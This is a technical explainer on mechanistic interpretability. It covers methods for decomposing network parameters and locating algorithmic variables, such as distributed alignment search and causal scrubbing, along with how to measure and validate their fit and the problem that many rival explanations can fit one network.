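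Parameter decomposition looks for such pieces in a trained network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three conditions for them: they must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, estimated which pieces mattered on an input from how the output responded to tiny changes. Lee Sharkey, one of its inventors, calls the approach a kind of "model unmerging" in The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*. In this first method, a piece could be as large as the whole network, so running it took a lot of compute. The method was also sensitive to its settings and tended to shrink the weights it learned. The stochastic method improved on all these problems, though still on small models.

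The 2026 successor is adversarial parameter decomposition, from Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, plus a remainder that training keeps small. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.
2. Train a helper network to give each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token, with a penalty on high values so that few pieces count as necessary.
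3. Multiply each piece by a number m between g and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount or vanish.
4. Run the network with the altered weights and penalise any change in its output probabilities.
5. Add a penalty for pieces that are necessary on many inputs, to discourage one piece from combining several unrelated jobs.

Step 3 requires the output to stay the same under every permitted combination of multipliers. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so a more lenient test would call both unnecessary. Step 3 counts both as necessary because deleting only one changes the score by 5.

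Nobody can try every combination, so the stochastic method draws multipliers at random. Random draws can miss the most damaging combinations. Imagine 100 supposedly unnecessary pieces, half of which add 1 to a score and half of which subtract 1. With random multipliers, the errors mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 3. Keeping all the pieces that add and deleting all the pieces that subtract moves it by 50. Braun and colleagues therefore add a search for the most damaging multipliers and train the decomposition to withstand them.

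Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They compared it with transcoders, which imitate a layer with a sparse network much as an autoencoder imitates activations. The method achieved a better trade-off between using few parts and reproducing the output, and its parts were about as easy to interpret. It also split attention layers into understandable parts that span several heads, which autoencoders and transcoders have struggled to do. As a demonstration, they rewrote by hand the part of the model that predicts emoticons, and the model changed as they expected.

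In their post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun and colleagues say that the search for damaging multipliers seemed important for finding out which pieces really mattered, and that this casts some doubt on the subnetworks found by most other methods. They also call the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about (narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2026), but this is a forecast. Their 67-million-parameter model is more than a hundred times smaller than the Llama model with the weekday circle, and they aren't confident that they have chosen the best penalties.

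Another approach is to train networks whose weights are easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimer, 2026) studied transformers that keep only a small share of their weights, and found that 12 to 31% of single weights had one short description of their use. That is a surprisingly high share for single weights, but most still lack such a description, and companies don't deploy networks like these.

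Goodfire alone backed neurons, curves and weights within a single year, but these choices are largely compatible because they can apply to different parts of a network. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's technical chief, Dan Balsam, expects to use a method that finds multi-dimensional subspaces for the residual stream, something close to neurons for MLP layers, and parameter decomposition for attention. This makes sense given how each component works. However, an account of one behaviour may then have to combine several kinds of part, which gives researchers more ways to make an algorithm fit.

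Causal abstraction treats a network as a causal model in which the activations are the values of the variables and the weights determine the rules for computing them. Deleting some of the weights changes a rule and can show that the network depends on them, while an interchange intervention changes a value. So someone who has found the weights that compare two objects still has to identify where the result is represented, which is a neuron, a direction or a subspace in some layer's activation space.

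## Finding the directions for a variable and measuring the fit

Anyone who knew the weights of the hierarchical equality network that stored G1 and G3 could write down the direction for H1, but in a trained network nobody knows the direction in advance. Early work on causal abstraction tested groups of neurons one at a time, which becomes impractical in larger layers. A layer of 32 neurons has about 600 million groups of 16. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) estimates that testing them all on one small task would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years. The search would still miss every direction that mixes neurons. The paper's alternative, distributed alignment search, took 502 seconds on the same task.

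### Distributed alignment search

The method starts from a finished algorithm and then looks for its variables in the network, an order that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and a variable of the algorithm, and fix the number k of dimensions that the variable may occupy.
2. Draw many pairs of inputs, a base and a source. For each pair, run the algorithm on the base with the variable set to its value on the source, and record the answer.
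3. Start with a random rotation of the layer. Rotate the base and source activations, replace k of the base's coordinates with the source's, rotate back, and let the network finish its run on the base.
4. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the network gives a higher probability to the answer recorded in step 2. The network's own weights stay frozen. Repeat steps 3 and 4 over the training pairs.
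5. On pairs that played no part in the training, count how often the network gives the algorithm's answer.

In symbols, the intervention in step 3 replaces the base activation with

h* = R⁻¹(P₀Rh(b) + P₁Rh(s)).

Here h(b) and h(s) are the layer's activations on the base and the source. R is an orthogonal matrix, a rotation, possibly with a reflection, that preserves lengths and right angles. P₁ keeps the k coordinates that belong to the variable and sets the rest to zero, while P₀ does the reverse. R⁻¹ undoes the rotation. When k is 1, the formula reduces to the earlier one for replacing a coordinate, with the source's coordinate as the target value. Each additional variable in the algorithm adds a term with its own source and coordinates.

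Step 4 makes the following loss small:

Loss(R) = −Σ log p(y | b, h*).

The sum runs over the training pairs, y is the answer the algorithm predicts, and p(y | b, h*) is the probability the network gives to y when it runs on b with h* in place. This is the cross-entropy loss. A pair adds 0.11 to the loss if the network gives y a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. Gradient descent reduces the loss by changing only R.

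The coordinates that belong to no variable keep their base values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats these coordinates as irrelevant to the behaviour, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this. If a researcher looks for only one of an algorithm's two variables, these coordinates probably encode the other.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has only two hidden neurons. Its inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, and it should answer "true" only if both are 1. The neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

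H1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2 and H2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2.

The answer is true if H1 + H2 − 1.8 is above zero. To find the direction for x1, we only need to learn its angle, because the space has two dimensions. The table gives the value of H1 + H2 − 1.8 after a swap along each of three candidate directions.

| Direction | Base (0, 1), source (1, 1): should become true | Base (1, 1), source (1, 0): should stay true |
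|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees (the first neuron) | −0.26, false | 0.42, true |
| 20 degrees | 0.08, true | 0.08, true |
| 40 degrees | 0.12, true | −0.40, false |

At 0 degrees, the swap brings over too little of x1. At 40 degrees, it also brings over some of x2, which should stay unchanged. Training on both kinds of pair moves the angle towards 20 degrees.

### What a useless intervention scores

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network's answer after the intervention matches the algorithm's. It is easy to misread because an intervention that does nothing can score well.

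The two-neuron network has four possible bases and four possible sources, which makes 16 pairs. In eight of them the base has x2 = 0, so the answer is false whatever the value of x1. In the other eight, the source's x1 differs from the base's in only four. The intervention should therefore change the answer in just those four pairs, and a researcher who swapped nothing would score 12 out of 16, or 75%.

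Swapping the first neuron gets 15 pairs right. A score of 94% sounds nearly perfect, but it means that the swap failed in one of the four pairs where it had anything to do. The direction at 40 degrees gets 13 right, or 81%. It helps to ask how much of the distance between the useless score and a perfect one the intervention covers:

(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

This gives 75% for the first neuron and 25% for the direction at 40 degrees. A researcher can also choose the pairs so that half of the interventions should change the answer, which lowers the baseline to 50%.

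### Two results from 2023

Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality, using random lists of numbers as the objects, until its accuracy was perfect even on objects that were not in the training data. They then searched each layer for the two comparisons. The baseline was about 50%.

| Parts swapped | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best group of neurons found by trial | 60% | 56% | 52% |
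| Neurons closest to the learned directions | 73% | 56% | 48% |
| Learned directions (16 neurons per layer, eight directions per comparison) | 100% | 57% | 50% |

The rotation succeeded only in the first layer, where one direction per comparison gave 88% accuracy and two gave 97%. The later layers probably fit worse because the network had already begun to merge the two comparisons into an answer. These accuracies were measured on the training pairs, but memorisation is unlikely to explain them, because there were 640,000 pairs and the rotation matrix has only 256 entries.

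Geiger and colleagues also tested a wrong algorithm, in which the network only stores the first object and does all the comparing in the last step. It never scored above 55%. They then applied a second rotation within the directions for the first comparison, looking for a part that held the first object's identity. That scored 51%, so the network seems to store whether the objects match, not just the objects themselves.

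The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A subspace matched to the relation between the words (whether the first entails the second) reached 100% accuracy. But it could also be split, with 98% accuracy, into smaller parts that held the words' identities. Swapping in a different pair of words also swaps in the relation between them, so the perfect score didn't show that this part of the network had computed the relation.

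*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Alpaca is very old and weak by current standards. The paper's version of the method, Boundless DAS, also removes the need to fix the subspace size by hand. It gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, which sets how much of that coordinate comes from the source, and learns these weights together with the rotation. The weights gradually become zeros and ones during training.

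The task was to say yes if an amount, such as $3.50, lay between two prices given in the instruction, and no otherwise. Alpaca got this right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues wrote down four algorithms that would all solve the task perfectly:

- Check whether the amount is above the lower price, and leave the rest to the final step.
- Check the amount against the lower price and, separately, against the upper price, then combine the two results.
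- Find the midpoint of the two prices, and compare the amount's distance from it with half the width of the range.
- Store the whole range as one variable, and compare the amount with it at the end.

| Algorithm | Best accuracy | Random rotation | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower price only | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Both prices | 86% | 50% | 72% |
| Midpoint | 70% | 60% | 25% |
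| Whole range | 72% | 60% | 30% |

The baselines differ because interventions on some variables change the correct answer more often than interventions on others. Without correcting for this, the gap between 72% and 86% looks modest. The first algorithm doesn't specify how the network handles the upper price, so its lead over the second isn't a reason to think that Alpaca ignores that price. The two accounts are compatible, but the second includes more claims about what the network computes.

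Each accuracy in the table is the highest over many token positions and seven layers, from the best of three training runs. This selection inflates the results for all four algorithms. The network's mistakes lower the accuracies, because the algorithms always answer correctly. A network that is wrong 15% of the time will usually disagree with them on some inputs even if it follows the right steps. On inputs that Alpaca got wrong, the account with both prices still reached 71%, which suggests that Alpaca was using similar steps there and narrowly missing the right answer.

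The directions also worked in situations where Wu and colleagues had not trained them, which is more convincing evidence. They learned a rotation for the lower-price check with the range fixed at $5.49 to $8.49, then tested it with a range of $2.51 to $5.51. Accuracy was 94% on the old range and 95% on the new one. Directions for both prices kept an accuracy of 83% when irrelevant text came before the instruction, and also when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. Directions that only made the word "yes" more likely would have failed the True/False test.

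### Which methods locate variables best

The study of Alpaca didn't compare its method with many others. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods. In its section on variables, a method has to find a given variable of a given algorithm in a language model, and interchange interventions on a hidden test set measure how well it did. Most of the models have between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The benchmark excludes inputs that the model answers wrongly, which avoids the problem with Alpaca's mistakes.

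The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1 8B. The first figure is the average over layers, and the figure in brackets is for the best layer. "Position" is the place of the right option in a multiple-choice question, and "country" is the country of a city in the prompt. "Carry" is the 1 carried in two-digit addition. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, which needs no carrying, swapping this variable should change the answer from 42 to 32.

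| Method | Position | Country | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 77% (91%) | 58% (64%) | 54% (65%) |
| Learned selection of neurons | 66% (73%) | 53% (59%) | 47% (58%) |
| Learned selection of sparse autoencoder features | 58% (65%) | 50% (57%) | 38% (55%) |
| Whole activation | 46% (68%) | 47% (53%) | 35% (45%) |

Distributed alignment search did best fairly consistently, but it has the advantage of being the only one of these methods that fits its directions to the algorithm. The selection methods use the algorithm only to choose from existing neurons or features. Sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than plain neurons, even though researchers developed the technique because neurons seemed to be the wrong units.

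Replacing the whole activation does badly on that test because half of the prompts are about an attribute that the intervention should not change. If the source is about a different city, replacing everything changes the country, but also the continent and the language.

Nobody convincingly located the carry variable. In the smaller Gemma-2 model, the results were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no such variable, or may store it in a way that rotations can't capture. Researchers can't tell which from a failed search. Wu and colleagues say that their own method can miss structure that is there, and that researchers can test only the algorithms they think of.

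Later that year, the organisers of a workshop opened the benchmark to competing teams. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that only one team entered the part on variables. Its two methods add non-linear functions to distributed alignment search. On Llama, both raised the average score for the country variable from 58% to 70%. One raised the score for the position variable from 77% to 81%, but the other made no progress on the carry variable, scoring 53%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, and call for more controls. Since non-linear maps can reach perfect scores on networks that don't follow the algorithm, the higher scores may not be an improvement.

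### Controls and causal scrubbing

A rotation matrix for one of Alpaca's layers has 16.8 million entries, so even a purely linear search has a lot of freedom. The easiest control is to replace the learned rotation with a random one. At one of the best locations in Alpaca, this lowered the accuracy for both prices from 83% to 53%. The learned directions therefore work better than random ones there, but since the random rotation wasn't trained, the comparison doesn't show that training found the directions rather than created them.

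A fairer control is to run the same search on a network that can't do the task. Geiger and colleagues did this with random, untrained networks on hierarchical equality. In small networks, the search did no better than chance. When they made the hidden layer much larger than the 16-number input, accuracy rose above chance, because a large enough set of random mechanisms includes some that happen to change the output in useful ways.

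Wu and colleagues ran the search on a LLaMA with random weights. The directions it found scored up to 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the more common answer. Some of them reliably pushed the model towards yes or no but didn't distinguish between the two, and the search could equally well find directions that pushed it towards "dog" and "give". Accuracy fell to 0% on the tests with new ranges, added text and new answer words, and also on a second random network. Held-out pairs of the same kind as the training pairs are therefore a weak test for a large model. A test on prompts that differ in some way irrelevant to the algorithm is much harder to pass by luck.

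A wrong algorithm is a useful control only if the network could plausibly have used it. The midpoint algorithm is a plausible candidate for Alpaca, since it solves the task perfectly and a person might well use it.

These controls test one variable at a time, whereas causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a whole hypothesis at once. The hypothesis specifies which facts about the input matter to each part of the network. The researcher then replaces each part's activation with its activation on another input, chosen at random from those that share the facts that matter to that part. For parts that don't matter under the hypothesis, the replacement can come from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

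The hierarchical equality network from earlier shows how this works. On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), its first hidden layer is (0, 0, 1, 0), and the answer is no. Under the hypothesis, H1 and H2 matter only for whether the first pair matches, and H3 and H4 only for whether the second does. We can therefore take H1 and H2 from (0, 0, 1, 1), whose first pair also matches, and H3 and H4 from (1, 0, 0, 1), whose second pair also differs. The layer becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), and the answer is still no. Under the rival account, which compares A1 with A3, we could take H1 and H2 from (1, 0, 1, 0). As before, that swap changes the answer to yes, so the rival account fails.

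With an ordinary interchange intervention, researchers predict a particular change, whereas with scrubbing they predict no change. Scrubbing also tests the parts of the network that an account leaves out, but a cautious hypothesis passes too easily. The hypothesis that every detail of the input matters everywhere permits no real replacement, so it gets a perfect score without explaining anything.

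### Testing the measure itself

Researchers can check whether interchange accuracy, or any other score, can tell good explanations from bad ones by testing it on systems they already understand. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten simulated systems, each with an agreed explanation. For each one, they then changed either the system or the explanation so that the two no longer matched. A good measure should accept the original pair and reject the altered versions.

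They tried more than thirty measures. Some compared outputs, some compared how strongly each input affects the output, and others tested whether a probe could read the explanation's variables from the system. Only measures based on interventions reliably separated valid from invalid explanations, and only if they also intervened on the parts the explanation leaves out.

Interchange accuracy falls short of this in two ways. It compares only the final answers, so it can miss an intermediate variable that takes the wrong value. It also doesn't test the researcher's assumption that the unmatched parts don't matter. Suppose the two-neuron network had a third neuron that forced the answer to "false" whenever a third input was present, and the test pairs never included that input. Every interchange on x1 and x2 would succeed, even though the account of the network would be wrong.

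Méloux and colleagues propose a replacement, the causal abstraction error. They sample an intervention on the explanation, make the matching intervention on the system, and measure how much the results differ. Some interventions change parts of the system that have no counterpart in the explanation, and these should not affect the explanation. The error is the average or the largest difference over many samples. It passed every test on all ten systems, and its value could stabilize after as few as 30 interventions.

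Taken literally, the last requirement seems too strict. The small hierarchical equality network has a second hidden layer that the algorithm leaves out. Forcing that layer's neurons changes the answer, yet the algorithm is still a good description of what the first layer stores and how the answer depends on it. Méloux and colleagues' result supports the measure, but they matched the parts to the variables by hand in every system, so it doesn't cover the case where a search learns the match and may learn too much.

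Another problem is that most studies report a single percentage with no margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats an accuracy as an estimate of what one would get from all the inputs and interventions that the claim is about. If someone tests n pairs, chosen at random and fixed in number beforehand, then with probability 1 − δ the true value is within

√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

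of the measured one. For 1,000 pairs and 95% confidence, this is 4.3 percentage points. A margin of one point takes more than 18,000 pairs. With 50 pairs, which is how many questions the hidden multiple-choice test set of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark contains, the margin is 19 points. The formula is cautious, and testing two methods on the same questions allows a finer comparison, but small differences on that task mean little.

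The formula is also valid only if nobody looks at the results early, but researchers often check after a few hundred pairs and stop when the number looks good. Asiaee gives intervals that stay valid however often researchers check. The simplest version widens the margin for 1,000 pairs from 4.3 to about 9.5 points. A better version takes advantage of scores that vary little, and in Asiaee's experiments it needed 10 to 30 times fewer interventions to certify a claim. Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, if they give those results less weight in the average.

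Asiaee insists that a claim should name the interventions it covers. Swapping each variable with a probability of 10% is a much milder test than swapping each with a probability of 50%, so the two accuracies measure different things. In experiments on small image networks and on a circuit in GPT-2, the choice of interventions visibly affected the results, and some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support. Naming the interventions and reporting an interval don't help if the interventions are badly chosen. For example, the 94% for the first neuron in the two-neuron network would still be misleading if the interval around it were narrow.

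### Matching the claim to the evidence

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often make a stronger kind of claim than their evidence supports. They sort claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which has association at the bottom, intervention in the middle and counterfactuals at the top. Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

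| Type of claim | Example | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | One can tell from this layer whether the model will refuse | A probe that predicts refusal | Whether the layer has any part in causing refusal |
| Intervention | Changing this direction changes how often the model refuses | Ablations or interchanges over a set of prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works the same way on new jailbreaks |
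| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse | The result of that change on that same prompt | Whether the same change would work on other prompts |

Good written descriptions of sparse autoencoder features belong in the first row, because they show only that someone can predict when a feature is active. An ablation of a circuit belongs in the second row, because it shows that the circuit matters on the tested prompts, but not that the behaviour happens only in that circuit. Interchange accuracy, which is an average over pairs, also belongs in the second row. For Alpaca, it supports the claim that replacing certain directions changes the answer as the price-checking algorithm predicts, on the kinds of prompt Wu and colleagues tried.

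Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, but that seems too pessimistic for the narrowest claims, which concern the effect of a particular change on a particular prompt. A researcher can run the network again on exactly the same prompt with one activation changed, and the result is the counterfactual. Claims about what a direction means are harder to verify, because the researcher has to know that the change altered one concept and left the others alone.

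Joshi and colleagues ask whether the evidence for such claims rules out other explanations or fits several equally well, which they call the identifiability question. If positive reviews in a data set are always about films and negative ones always about restaurants, no swap between two of these reviews can show whether a direction stands for sentiment or for topic. More pairs of the same kind would make the accuracy estimate more precise but still wouldn't distinguish the two explanations. To do that, the researcher needs a review that breaks the pattern, such as a positive review of a restaurant.

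## Whether another algorithm would fit as well

Even if an algorithm passes every interchange test on a network, a different algorithm may pass them all too. Philosophers argued about a version of this problem long before it arose in neural networks.

### Walls that run word processors

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam suggested that a physical system performs a computation if someone can map its states to the computation's states so that the two change in step. He later rejected this idea in *Representation and Reality* (1988), arguing that almost any object passes this test for almost any computation. John Searle similarly complained in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him would count as running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules would match the program's structure.

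Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B, and a rock warming in the sun goes through four different temperatures. If we map the first and third temperatures to A and the other two to B, the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. A different map makes the same rock go through A, A, B, B. We can make such a map for any sequence of states, as long as the rock is in a new state at each step.

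David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a computation has more structure than a sequence of states. As Geiger, Harding and Icard describe his view, a computation's state has several components. Each needs its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. An object that performs the hierarchical equality algorithm would need one part for B1 and another for B2, and changing either would have to change the answer in the right way. The warm rock has no such parts. Constructive abstraction makes this requirement precise, so it seemed to rule out rocks and walls.

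### A map that contains the answers

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this demand rules out very little if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Their theorem says that every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that meets five assumptions:

- One can list the possible inputs, even if the list never ends. This is true of text and of digital images.
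- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always give different activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for transformers with random weights.
- Every answer is reachable from every layer, which means that some activation of the layer makes the network give that answer.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own coordinate, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and to leave at least one coordinate unused in every layer.
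- The network solves the task.

Hierarchical equality with objects that are 0 or 1 illustrates the proof. The task has 16 possible inputs, which we number. We assume that a layer has three neurons and gives each input a different activation. We choose a map that turns the activation for input n into the point (n, n, n), and we assign the first coordinate to B1, the second to B2, and the third to no variable. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can look up the value of B1 from the first coordinate alone.

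If we run input 15 with B1 taken from input 9, we get the point (9, 15, 15), which no input produces without a swap. We can therefore choose which activation the map turns this point back into. We work out the algorithm's answer and choose an activation that makes the network give the same one. The three coordinates allow 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations, and only 16 come from ordinary inputs. For the other 4,080, the map in effect stores the algorithm's answers.

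The network contributes very little here, because the map makes the comparison. The network's early layers only have to keep the inputs distinct, and its later layers only have to be able to produce both answers. To match the alternative algorithm that compares A1 with A3, we would fill in the key with that algorithm's answers instead.

The small hand-built network for this task violates the assumption about lost information, because the inputs (0, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0) produce the same activations in the first hidden layer. A1 equals A3 in only the second input, so no map of any kind can recover that comparison from the layer. A network that discards information its task doesn't require is harder to misdescribe, but trained networks may not discard much. Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activations in the networks they trained on hierarchical equality.

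This leaves researchers with what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss quantities that the network stores non-linearly. If they allow more complex maps, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. Researchers working on probes faced the same problem and never settled it.

### Fitting untrained networks

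The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues compare it to an extreme form of overfitting, because building the map requires complete knowledge of the network and of every intervention. So they also tested whether training could find such maps. They ran distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network in place of the rotation, which let the map bend activation space and still be undone exactly.

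The first experiment used a three-layer network, 16 neurons wide, that had learned hierarchical equality. With rotations, the two comparisons were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first, as in the 2023 study of this task. With the reversible network, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer. So the earlier conclusion that the comparisons are in the first layer depends on assuming that the network stores them linearly.

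They then tested the same network before any training. The most complex map scored over 80% in the best of five runs. If a useless intervention scores about 50%, as it did in 2023, the map closed at least 60% of the gap between that and a perfect score, even though the network had learned nothing. As training went on, simpler maps came to score as well as the most complex one.

The other task was indirect object identification, in which a model given "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" should continue with "Anna". The hypothesised algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. In the example, Anna, Tom and Tom are followed by the answer, Anna, so the pattern is ABBA. Sutter and colleagues intervened on the middle layer of each of four Pythia language models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

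| Model | Does it learn the task? | Non-linear map before training | Non-linear map after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31M and 70M | No | Perfect fit | Weaker fit |
| 160M and 410M | Yes | Perfect fit | Perfect or nearly perfect fit |

A model that can't do the task can still match an algorithm that does it perfectly, because interchange accuracy counts only the runs with a swap. In those runs, the map sets the activation that the later layers receive, so it can supply the answer. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the network has to compute the answer itself. The theorem doesn't cover models that can't do the task, because it assumes that the network solves it.

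Linear maps gave much more plausible results. The 410M model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible network achieved an almost perfect fit at every step, including step 0, before any training. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only at the end of training, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so the maps themselves may have learned part of the task.

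No map fit the wrong algorithm from the 2023 study, in which the network only stores the first object. Neurons, rotations and reversible networks all stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible network, since the first object's identity still seemed to be present in the activations. This is plausible because swapping B1 brings over a single yes or no, while swapping the first object brings over four numbers that the map would have to compare with the base's second object.

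Geiger, Harding and Icard take the experiments to show that the maps the theorem guarantees are strikingly hard to find. That is true for the first-object algorithm but not for the others. The failure to find a map for the first-object algorithm is still slightly reassuring, because it suggests that a flexible map of ordinary size can't yet match a network to every algorithm.

### Tens of thousands of accounts of one network

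Rival accounts can also arise without strange maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues allowed only groups of neurons as parts, and chose networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The researchers tested both of the usual ways to reach an explanation. One of them, "where-then-what", finds a circuit and then interprets its neurons. The researchers tried deleting every possible set of neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates that fit together. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

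A single neuron can be read in more than one way. Suppose it adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count activations above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only those above 1.5. Both readings are correct, and each allows different readings of the neurons in the next layer.

Distributed alignment search follows a "what-then-where" order, in which researchers first propose an algorithm and then search for where the network implements it. But a task can have more than one candidate algorithm. XOR, for example, can be computed as "one or the other, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested two algorithms of this kind and found 159 ways to match them to neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

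They repeated the searches on many networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between neurons and an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it left less spare capacity, but didn't reduce it to one.

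These numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. If a network is redundant and contains two working copies of the same gate, accounts that mention different copies are both true. XOR also has only four inputs (with a little noise added), so there is little data to rule out alternative accounts. But the researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Redundancy also doesn't explain how one neuron can be both an AND gate and an OR gate.

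### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only rotations. This blocks their proof, because a rotation of a three-neuron layer has only three adjustable angles, far too few to store an answer key with 4,080 entries. The restriction also has some independent support, since the next layer can read a direction directly. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention this as a decent heuristic for which information a network can easily use.

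Requiring matches to be linear rules out less in larger layers, where even linear searches have scored above chance on random networks. The requirement would also hide any variable that a network stores non-linearly, as some small recurrent networks do. It doesn't rule out the rival accounts in the XOR results either, because those used only groups of neurons. Linearity therefore removes the most absurd matches, but a researcher who finds a good linear match still has to check whether a different algorithm has one too.

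### Success on inputs nobody has tried

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion. On their definition, if any translation is allowed, nearly every network implements every algorithm for its task. They don't find this alarming, because the translation still gives a researcher complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that not every true claim of this kind explains something.

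A good explanation, they argue, should let us predict what the network will do in cases nobody has observed. This matters because researchers see only a small sample of a network's behaviour, they may want to know what it will do after more training, and most tasks have no sharp boundary. Suppose a child can do hierarchical equality with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that she compares each pair and then compares the results. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect her to be able to do the task with arrows, and if she can't, we were wrong about what she had learned.

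The answer key fails this test because it has no entries for new inputs. Sutter and colleagues similarly found that the non-linear maps did badly on the indirect object task when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences. By contrast, Geiger, Harding and Icard cite 2025 work in which Huang and colleagues found variables using only linear maps, then used those variables to predict whether models would get unfamiliar versions of a task right. One version of the price comparison task, for instance, gave the price in Turkish lira.

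This is the most convincing of the replies, but it depends on what counts as a new input. The non-linear maps generalised to fresh examples of the same kind as the training data and failed only on new names. A map could also learn to do the comparison itself instead of memorising answers. It would then succeed on new objects for the same reason that a network trained on the task does, even though the network under study did not make the comparison. Testing on new inputs therefore detects memorisation well, but it detects a map that has learned the task much less reliably.

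Testing on new inputs doesn't help when every possible input has already been tested. XOR has only four inputs, and both of the matched algorithms give the right answer on all four.

### The shortest description

Another approach is to charge for complexity. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, start from the principle of minimum description length, which says that the best account of some data is the one that lets us write down the data in the fewest bits. For a network, the total has two parts:

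total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover the network's behaviour.

The second part measures how unfaithful the explanation is. Since anyone can inspect the network exactly, Gauderis and colleagues propose setting an acceptable level of error and then looking for the shortest explanation within that limit. They also require the explanation to cover each part of the network separately, so it can't just describe the network's outputs.

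This counts against the answer key, because the algorithm appears twice, once as the explanation and again inside the map that makes it fit. But the repetition may add little length, because a short program could compute the map instead of listing its entries. The program would try every input until it found the one that produces a given coordinate, run the algorithm, and then search for an activation that leads to the right answer. It would be far too slow for a real network, but it takes only a few lines to write, while a rotation of a 16-neuron layer has 256 entries. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that standard measures of length assume unlimited computing power and so describe human readers poorly, and they suggest a measure for observers with limited computing power as future work.

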